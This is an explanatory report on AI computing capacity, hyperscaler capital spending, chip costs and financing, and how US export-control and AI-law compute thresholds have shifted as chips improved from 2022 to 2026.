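The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert this into a number of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a B200 in a rack about 2,090, including each chip's share of the server and other computing equipment. OpenAI's capacity could therefore power 1.3 million H100s or 0.9 million B200s (2.3 million H100-equivalents). Epoch AI assumes a mix similar to Nvidia's sales, with a delay for installation, and estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million.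 The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

Anthropic's figure is less certain because the main evidence, a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that its competitor OpenAI wrote for investors. Anthropic also spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. For DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, the main uncertainty is how their parent companies divide their chips internally.

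The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's running capacity if installation takes three months, and about half if it takes six. Much of the rest probably runs recommendation systems for advertising and social media, models from smaller developers, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used somewhat less than a fifth of the running capacity. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both companies grew at OpenAI's pace and the world's total kept tripling, their combined share would double about every two and a half years and reach around four fifths within five years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the supply of chips.

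## Capital spending on AI computing, 2022 to 2026

Most of the money for AI chips comes from a few very large companies. The biggest spenders are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which the industry calls hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Every quarter they report their capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and machinery. These are the amounts per calendar year, in billions of dollars:

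| | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 32 | 28 | 156 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 41 | 155 |
| 2024 | 84 | 53 | 39 | 76 | 251 |
| 2025 | 135 | 91 | 72 | 118 | 416 |
| 2026, first nine months | about 180 | 132 | 86 | 118 | over 515 |
| 2026, company guidance | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The totals for 2024 and 2025 are from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and those for 2026 are from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* has similar totals of $159 billion for 2022 and $154 billion for 2023, but it does not list the companies it covers.

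Spending was flat in 2023, the first year after the release of ChatGPT. Amazon and Meta cut theirs, and Google took more than a year to speed up its construction. Spending has since grown quickly and fairly steadily. Epoch AI, whose data also includes the software and cloud company Oracle, fitted a trend of 72% growth a year from spring 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% interval 66% to 78%).

In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. They will have to spend about the same amount in the fourth quarter to reach the low end of their guidance.

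### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's data-centre revenue has grown even faster. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 is mostly calendar 2025.

| Period | Data-centre revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 15 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 48 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 115 |
| Fiscal 2026 | 194 |
| August to October 2026 | 107.6 |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter was almost as high as in all of fiscal 2025. The company's total revenue for the quarter was $115.8 billion, including nearly $20 billion from the Rubin platform in its first quarter of volume shipments, according to Tom's Hardware.

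Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to hyperscalers that quarter, 71% more than a year earlier. Sales to everyone else, including smaller AI cloud companies and industrial firms, almost tripled to $47.5 billion. Capital spending by the four largest companies therefore excludes a large and fast-growing part of the market.

The $60.1 billion equals about 29% of the four companies' capex. The comparison is rough because the two quarters are a month apart and Nvidia may count other companies as hyperscalers, but most of the capex clearly goes to other things.

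### What the capex figures contain

None of the companies discloses how much of its capex is for AI. IEEE ComSoc (2025), the blog of an engineers' society, put the share at about 75%. Alphabet reported that in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres, but some of those servers handle ordinary web searches and videos.

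Amazon's total is the least specific to AI because it also includes warehouses, robots and satellites. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion in 2025, so treating the whole amount as data-centre spending overstates it by about $38 billion.

Leases cause larger problems for comparing companies' capex. Under a finance lease, a company uses an asset for most of its useful life and pays in instalments, much as if it had borrowed money to buy it. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent and isn't counted in capex. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft counts the full value of a new finance lease at the start, Meta counts the repayments as it makes them, and Alphabet and Oracle report only cash purchases.

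In July 2026 Microsoft lowered its capex forecast for the year from $190 billion to $175 billion because of an accounting change. Its plans stayed the same. CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* reported that the company had begun to use a period of 25 years instead of 15 in its accounting for data-centre leases. *Over $700 Billion for 2026*, an article on a data-centre industry site, explains that these leases now count as operating leases. Under the old method, the four companies' combined guidance would be about $15 billion higher. Microsoft later cut its forecast by another $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late.

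Some projects hardly appear in capex. Meta owns 20% of a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana, and other investors own the rest. Meta's payments to use the site will count as operating costs. This project and a similar one in Texas are expected to cost $41 billion in total.

Fiscal years add to the confusion, since Microsoft's ends in June. All four of these figures for Microsoft are correct:

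| Period and method | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 (July 2024 to June 2025), cash only | 64.6 |
| Calendar 2025, cash only | 83.1 |
| Calendar 2025, with finance leases and unpaid equipment | 118 |
| Fiscal 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026), cash only | 115.9 |

The fiscal-year figures are from Microsoft's annual report, and the calendar-year cash figure is from Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*. Comparing Microsoft's cash spending in fiscal 2025 with another company's calendar-year total could understate Microsoft's share by almost half.

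Companies can also report spending before or after subtracting money they receive. Amazon's *AMZN Q4 2025 Earnings Release* gives $128.3 billion for 2025, after subtracting proceeds from equipment sales and incentives. The $134.7 billion in the first table does not subtract these proceeds and includes $2.9 billion of finance leases. Advance payments from customers can also be subtracted. If a customer pays $5 billion up front towards a $20 billion data centre, the cloud company's spending is $20 billion gross but $15 billion net.

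### One dollar from the cloud company to the chip factory

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* makes it possible to trace where the money for a chip goes. The estimate covers the finished accelerator module but not the server or rack around it. Memory costs $2,900, packaging $1,100, and the logic dies less than 15% of the total. Tom's Hardware reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had put the price of a Blackwell GPU at $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, each dollar that a cloud company pays for a B200 divides up like this:

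| Recipient | Cents |
|---|---|
| Memory makers | 8 |
| TSMC, for packaging | 3 |
| TSMC, for logic dies | under 3 |
| Other parts and packaging losses | about 4 |
| Nvidia's gross profit | 82 |

Nvidia pays for research, staff and taxes out of its 82 cents. Its overall gross margin was lower, at 74.8% in the latest quarter, partly because it also sells racks and other products that contain more parts bought from other companies. After all expenses and taxes, it kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as net income.

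The same purchase appears in several companies' accounts. The cloud company records $35,000 of capex, Nvidia records $35,000 of revenue, and the suppliers record about $6,400. Adding these gives about $76,400, more than twice the chip's price. If a server maker buys the chip from Nvidia and resells it inside a machine, its revenue also includes the chip's price. TSMC and the memory makers spend part of their income on new factories, so adding their capex would count some of the money again.

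To avoid double counting, one can count only the final purchase, or only the value each company adds. In the B200 example, Nvidia adds $28,600 and its suppliers add $6,400, for a total of $35,000.

Double counting also happens between cloud companies and their customers. OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 paid for the use of chips that Microsoft and others had already recorded as capex. It was an expense for OpenAI, but not an additional purchase of hardware. Google now sells some of its TPU systems to other companies. It records the chips it buys for these systems as inventory, and the customers record the systems as capex.

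Some suppliers also help finance the spending that generates their revenue, which makes that revenue a less independent sign of demand. Amazon invested $2.7 billion in Anthropic, a large AWS customer, in 2025, according to Amazon's annual report. Nvidia has agreed to provide up to $105 billion of credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI.

### Spending and computing per dollar

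Spending is growing 70% a year and chips are becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the amount of computing power added each year grows by a factor of about 2.2 (1.7 × 1.3) if chips' share of spending stays the same. On this basis, Epoch AI expected growth of two to three times a year. Most of the increase comes from spending, so it depends on companies continuing to find more money.

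Rising component prices slow the improvement in computing per dollar. If memory for a B200 doubled in price, the chip's production cost would rise from $6,400 to $9,300. If Nvidia passed on only the extra $2,900, the price would rise from $35,000 to $37,900 and a dollar would buy 8% less computing. If Nvidia instead raised its price in proportion to its costs, the chip would cost about $51,000 and a dollar would buy 31% less, which would more than cancel a year's improvement in chips.

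With the new prices it plans for the next fiscal year, Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72% to 73%, slightly above the low it forecasts for this winter but below the recent 74.8%. Server buyers also pay separately for ordinary memory, which has risen in price even more.

Higher component costs have already affected the hyperscalers. In April 2026, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) noted that executives were now complaining about these costs instead of a lack of capacity. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave the price of memory chips as the main reason, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025 on the same basis, so the increase raised its planned spending growth from 56% to 71%. If the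 added $20 billion went entirely to higher prices, Amazon would still get only 56% more equipment than in 2025.

### The cost and power of the largest clusters

Company accounts rarely show what a single AI cluster costs. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used public reports to collect data on 500 clusters from 2019 to 2025. They estimate that their data cover 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

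The computing power of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the performance of each chip contributed about equally, each growing about 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost and power needs both doubled every year. Computing power per dollar therefore improved by about 25% a year (2.5 divided by 2), close to the 30% that Epoch AI uses.

The largest system in March 2025 was Colossus, which the AI company xAI had built in Memphis. It had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion worth of hardware, and it required 300 megawatts of power. That is about $35,000 and 1,500 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the supporting equipment.

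If the trends continue, the leading system in 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues doubted that one site could get that much power and thought companies might spread training across several sites.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, aims to expand its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That would take 560,000 B200s, which would cost about $20 billion at $35,000 each and need about 1.2 gigawatts before cooling. Extending the study's trends to late 2026 gives about $22 billion and 1 gigawatt, so the plans are roughly on trend, though the cluster is not yet finished.

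### How long the chips will earn money

When a company buys a server, it pays immediately but deducts the cost from its profit gradually over the server's expected life, as depreciation. Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in fiscal 2026 and recorded $38.5 billion of depreciation and similar costs. Most of the recent spending has therefore yet to reduce profits.

Each company makes its own judgement of expected life. Alphabet generally uses six years for servers and networking equipment, and between seven and 40 for data centres. Amazon also used six years for its servers, but in January 2025 it cut the life of some of them to five. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, Amazon attributed the cut to the faster development of technology, particularly AI. The change added $1.4 billion to its costs that year.

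The choice of depreciation period matters more as spending grows. If all four hyperscalers spend 65% of their 2026 capex on servers and networking, as Alphabet does, the total is about $475 billion. Spread over six years, that is $79 billion a year, compared with $95 billion over five years and $158 billion over three. The difference in annual cost between six years and three is about as large as Amazon's profit for 2025.

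The five hyperscalers plan to add about $2 trillion of AI-related assets by 2030, according to a calculation quoted by IEEE ComSoc. At 20% a year, depreciation on those assets would be $400 billion, more than the companies' combined profits in 2025. This compares a future cost with past profits, and profits are rising. Microsoft's operating income grew 21% in fiscal 2026, even after higher depreciation. The 20% rate also assumes that the assets last five years, but buildings last much longer.

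The rental market supports the longer estimates for now. H100s cost more to rent in spring 2026 than they had several years earlier, so chips nearly four years old were still earning well. But this evidence comes from a shortage. If the supply of Rubin chips catches up with demand, older chips that use more power for the same work could lose value quickly, and the companies would have to write them down.

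### Cash and debt

Epoch AI compared operating cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in, with cash capex for the four hyperscalers and Oracle. Since 2023, their operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year and their cash capex about 70%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies as a group would then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to pay for further growth.

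Capital spending overtook operating cash flow at Alphabet and Meta sooner than Epoch AI's extrapolation implied, which was early 2027 for Alphabet and the second half of that year for Meta. Alphabet's free cash flow was already negative in the second quarter of 2026, and in the third it was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European Commission fine and the cost of building up TPU inventory. Meta (2026) reported minus $2.1 billion. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months, compared with plus $14.8 billion in the twelve months before. Only Microsoft still had large positive free cash flow, at $18.6 billion in the quarter. The four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, according to Fitzgerald.

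Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares, as Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reported. Lenders have become more cautious about the sector. The cost of insuring against default has risen across much of the AI industry, though Microsoft's remains the lowest among the largest technology companies, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

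The companies have also committed to heavy spending in future years. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its capex for 2026, plus $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations. Microsoft had $329 billion of data-centre leases that had not begun. Because these contracts are hard to exit, a fall in demand would hurt the companies for years even if they stopped ordering new chips.

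Nvidia has also taken on some of its customers' risk. Its guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, including $105 billion for the Ohio campus. It also has $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies, under which it sells them hardware and receives part of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum. If those customers ran into financial trouble, Nvidia could lose sales and have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time.

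A company can have negative free cash flow without being in danger. Calcbench's *The Stunning Capex of AI Hyperscalers in Context* (2026) notes that Amazon's capex also exceeded its operating cash flow in 2021 and 2022, and that the company recovered. All five companies are profitable, and earlier in 2026 investors wanted ten times as many of Google's new 100-year bonds as the company was offering. Oracle, which is smaller and new to this kind of spending, is less able to sustain negative free cash flow. Its cash capex rose from $6.7 billion in 2022 to $35.5 billion, or 58% of its revenue, in 2025.

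### Demand for cloud computing

The best argument that the spending can last is the growth of the cloud businesses that rent out the chips. These are their results for the third quarter of 2026:

| Business | Revenue, $ billion | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's AWS | 46.0 | 39% |
| Microsoft's Azure | 33.2 | 48% |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% |

Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's operating income also rose, from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Google Cloud's operating income roughly tripled to $11.1 billion. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Amazon and Microsoft both say that customers want more capacity than the companies can supply.

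Together, the three businesses had about $110 billion in revenue, 56% more than a year earlier, while the four hyperscalers' capex rose 84%. Some lag in revenue was bound to occur because a company pays for a data centre before it can rent out the chips. The gap would be a bad sign only if it stayed this wide after the new capacity opened. Not all of the revenue comes from AI, and Google Cloud's includes sales of TPU systems.

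Much of the demand also depends on a few AI developers. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. It therefore matters whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay such bills from their own income rather than with new money from investors. The most encouraging sign is Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May.

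Meta has no large cloud business through which to rent out spare chips, so it has to earn back its spending through advertising and new products such as its AI agent, Muse. Meta told investors in October that Muse needs a lot of computing, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year so that the product can become profitable.

Microsoft's shares rose after its October results, but Alphabet's fell almost 13% in a day, wiping out $500 billion of market value, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes worries about AI spending and slower growth in Google's search business.

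According to S&P Global (2026), an investment boom generally ends when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Cloud revenue and rents suggest that the hyperscalers had not reached that point by the autumn of 2026. But the returns so far come from chips they bought when spending was much lower and computing power was scarce. It is not yet clear whether the far larger purchases of 2026 will return more than they cost to finance.

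### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

All four hyperscalers have said their capital spending will rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Analysts whose forecasts Vanguard collected expect hyperscalers to spend $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, an increase of around 42%, and then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Oracle has said it expects its spending to peak in its current and next fiscal years.

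Nvidia forecasts revenue growth of about 75% in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, well above the 42% growth that analysts forecast for hyperscaler capex. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia gets a larger share of hyperscaler spending, charges more, or sells much more to other customers. Sales to other customers have been growing much faster than sales to hyperscalers, but the analysts may also be too cautious.

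Earlier forecasts of 2026 capital spending were too low. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc reported an expected total of about $600 billion, 36% more than in 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, nearing half a trillion dollars* came closer by extending the past trend, which gave $770 billion for the four companies and Oracle, though it noted that company statements and analysts pointed to slower growth. Some of the extra spending since then has gone to higher memory prices, so the trend may predict spending better than computing power.

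If spending leveled off and chips kept improving by 30% a year, the computing power added each year would grow by only 30%, compared with around 150% a year recently.

### Electricity

Each B200 in a rack uses about 2,090 watts, so a gigawatt can power about 480,000 of them. At analysts' estimated rack prices of $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, those racks would cost $17 billion to $23 billion. If all of Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue had come from such racks, they would need roughly 5 or 6 gigawatts, plus power for cooling. That is about three times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. This is only a rough guide to how much new power supply one quarter's sales require, because Rubin's prices and power needs are different.

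OpenAI expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. To reach 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, it would have to multiply its capacity by 2.5 each year. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

Companies cannot get this much electricity quickly just by spending more, because power stations, grid connections and data centres take years to build. More efficient chips help, since a company with a fixed power supply can replace old chips with new ones that do more work per watt. However, most of Rubin's efficiency gain depends on using shorter number formats.

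### Why further scaling might need an economic transformation

Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that even if power were plentiful, the leading AI developers could not keep expanding their computing power at the current rate for long without changing the whole economy. OpenAI was able to quadruple its computing power each year through 2025 because most of the world's AI chips were still used for other work. Once the leading developers use nearly all the chips, they could keep up that pace only if the world's total also quadrupled each year.

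For computing to grow fourfold a year while computing per dollar improves by 30% a year, spending would have to grow by a factor of about 3.1 a year (4 / 1.3). Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capital spending in 2027, a little under 1% of world output. At that growth rate, spending would reach about $3 trillion in 2028, $9 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, almost a quarter of current annual world output. If computing per dollar improved by 49% a year, as it did in Epoch AI's data for 2023 to 2025, spending in 2030 would still be around $19 trillion.

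No industry could raise that much money in an economy growing at its usual pace. Epoch AI therefore concludes that spending could follow this path only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. The conclusion depends on the fourfold rate, which is based on only two years of data from one company. A slower rate would delay the problem, but spending that grows much faster than the economy eventually runs into it.

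AI progress could continue even if computing power grew more slowly. Companies that spend the same amount every year still add chips for a while faster than old ones wear out, and each new generation of chips provides more computing power per dollar. Researchers can also find ways to train better models with the computing power they already have.

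## Rules written in fixed numbers, 2022 to 2026

Governments use fixed numbers in several of their rules on AI computing. US export rules set limits on chip speed, while AI laws in the European Union and some US states apply to models that took more than a certain number of operations to train. As chips get faster and computing gets cheaper, a fixed number gradually comes to cover different chips, models and companies.

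### The October 2022 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules for chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for sending the fastest AI chips to China, and the agency said it would normally refuse applications. It cited China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

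The rule covered a chip only if it reached both of these limits:

- Its connections to other chips, not counting memory, could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second in total.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format, was at least 4,800.

Multiplying operations per second by the number of bits puts different formats on a common scale. A chip reaches the limit of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion at 16 bits, which gives 4,992, and its links to other GPUs carry 600 gigabytes per second. Both limits were therefore at or just below the A100's figures, and the chip was more than two years old by then.

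Nvidia could keep selling in China by getting below just one of the limits. It made the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. Slower links hinder thousands of chips training one model together. But each H800 had the same 16-bit speed as an H100, more than three times what the rules would have allowed if they had limited only speed.

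### From link speed to silicon area

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the first rule were nearly as good for training AI models as those the rule covered. The bureau replaced the limit on link speed with one based on silicon area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes.

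The new rule also gave the speed measure a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a stricter definition:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits per number

Datasheet speeds already include the factor of 2, so TPP is the rated speed times the number of bits. Only dense ratings count, and if a chip's formats give different results, the highest applies.

The old definition used the bit length of the longest number going into or coming out of an operation. A tensor core multiplies 16-bit numbers but can return 32-bit sums, so an A100 could have scored either 4,992 or 9,984. Companies had complained that there were several ways to do the calculation. The new definition uses only the bit length of the numbers that the chip multiplies.

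Without a limit on links, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The agency therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. The A100's is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496 on 413 square millimetres, which is the same density, so cutting up the design would not help. These are the limits for data-centre chips:

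| TPP | Performance density | Needed for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | advance notice |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | advance notice |

The agency has 25 days to object after receiving advance notice. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China to more than 40 countries, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

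The A800 and H800 now needed licences. The rule exempted home-computer chips with a TPP below 4,800, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card was already slightly above that limit.

Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip with the H100's die but much lower computing speed. It performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its density is 2,368 / 814, or 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2. The H20 therefore required neither a licence nor advance notice.

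### The H20 and memory bandwidth

The 2023 rule had no limit on memory, and Nvidia took advantage of this too. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which made it a poor chip for training. It was good for running finished models, however, because its memory supplies data at 4 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.35. It could generate text for a single user about 20% faster than the H100, which the United States had banned.

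In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all, but it did not publish a new limit for all chips. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had built the H20 to comply with the published limits, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. In July the government said it would grant licences.

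### The January 2026 rule for the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far faster chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect the following month. Chips still need a licence, but the agency now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

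The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The rule's other example, AMD's MI325X, comes much closer to the limits, with a TPP of roughly 20,800 (1,300 × 16) and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits. As in 2022, the agency seems to have set the limits to fit particular chips. This time it included memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rule had left out.

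The rule also has conditions that do not depend on a chip's speed:

- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from each shipment.
- Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter has to certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
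- The buyer has to screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from renting the chips.

The certificate about factory capacity may be hard to give honestly in a shortage. The H200 uses an older process than Rubin, but TSMC has been converting equipment from that older process to make 3-nanometre chips, so H200 production could take capacity from newer products.

Chips that enter the United States to meet the testing requirement would presumably also be subject to a 25% tariff, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

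The agency justified the change by citing the benefits of American leadership in AI, and said the conditions should keep China's computing capacity from exceeding that of the United States. In 2022, its aim had instead been to deny China advanced computing for military use. The limit therefore rose more than fourfold, from 4,800 to 21,000, because policy had changed as well as technology.

### How far chips have moved past 4,800

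The original line of 4,800 still determines which chips need a licence. Nvidia's chips have moved far beyond it:

| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 0.5 |
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| B200 | 5,000 × 8 | 40,000 | 8.3 |
| B300 | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 12.5 |
| Rubin | 17,500 × 8 | 140,000 | 29 |

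Part of Rubin's lead comes from TPP counting a chip's highest score at any bit length. At 16 bits, Rubin would score 64,000, or 13 times the limit. TPP therefore overstates Rubin's advantage for a developer who trains in 16 bits.

A fixed export limit becomes stricter as chips improve. When the H20 was new, the best American chip had almost seven times its TPP, and Rubin now has 59 times as much. This helps if the purpose is to keep China well behind, because the gap grows without any new decision.

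The limit does not stop Chinese companies from making their own chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, five times the H20's. An American chip designed to stay below 4,800 would have trouble competing with it. This is an argument for a higher limit, but it is weakened by the fact that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and has depended partly on imported memory.

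### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

All these limits applied to shipping chips. The agency had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. In May 2026 the agency reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed licences to buy chips, as Quartz (2026) reported, but this did not settle the question of renting.

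A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 also restricts renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from any of 22 countries access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. The countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Linked data centres count as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and the requirement can apply to chips already installed.

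Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers operators who train models on behalf of such companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

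The number of chips that add up to 12 million TPP depends on the generation:

| Chip | Number equal to 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| A100 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | about 760 |
| B200 | 300 |
| Rubin | 86 |

One rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has a TPP of 10.1 million, which is below the limit, but two racks exceed it. A limit on combined TPP is harder to design around than a limit per chip, because making each chip slower or smaller doesn't change what the whole data centre can do. The limit will still seem smaller over time. It equals about 760 H100s, and OpenAI was already using the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

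The Biden administration had included such a limit in its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for chips worldwide but exempted purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer each year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That was about 1,700 H100s, or 192 Rubin GPUs. The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally withdrew it.

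The new limit may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not give it that power. If a court agreed with that earlier view, it could strike down the part of the rule that covers renting, regardless of the number used for the limit.

### Training thresholds

AI laws use a different quantity, the total number of operations in a model's training. For a typical language model, a good approximation is

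training FLOP = 6 × weights × tokens

Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-weight model in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens, so the training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion weights would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than its training compute implies, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

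US states have chosen a threshold ten times as high. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027.

To see how new chips change what these thresholds mean, one can calculate how long 72 chips, as many as in one Rubin rack, would need to reach 10^25 FLOP. If they run at 40% of their peak speed, the time is

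time = 10^25 / (72 × peak speed × 0.4)

For H100s at 16 bits, the denominator is 72 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or 2.85 × 10^16 operations per second. Dividing gives 351 million seconds. The results for the two generations are:

| Chips | Format | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 72 H100s | 16-bit | 11.1 years |
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 16-bit | 2.8 years |
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 8-bit | 7.5 months |

The last figure is optimistic, because memory may limit the chips' speed and training in 8 bits usually still runs some steps in 16 bits. Even at half that efficiency, a single rack could train a model above the EU threshold in 15 months, and ten racks could reach the American threshold of 10^26 in the same time.

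The law counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so the number format does not affect whether a model exceeds the threshold, but it does affect how many developers can afford to exceed it.

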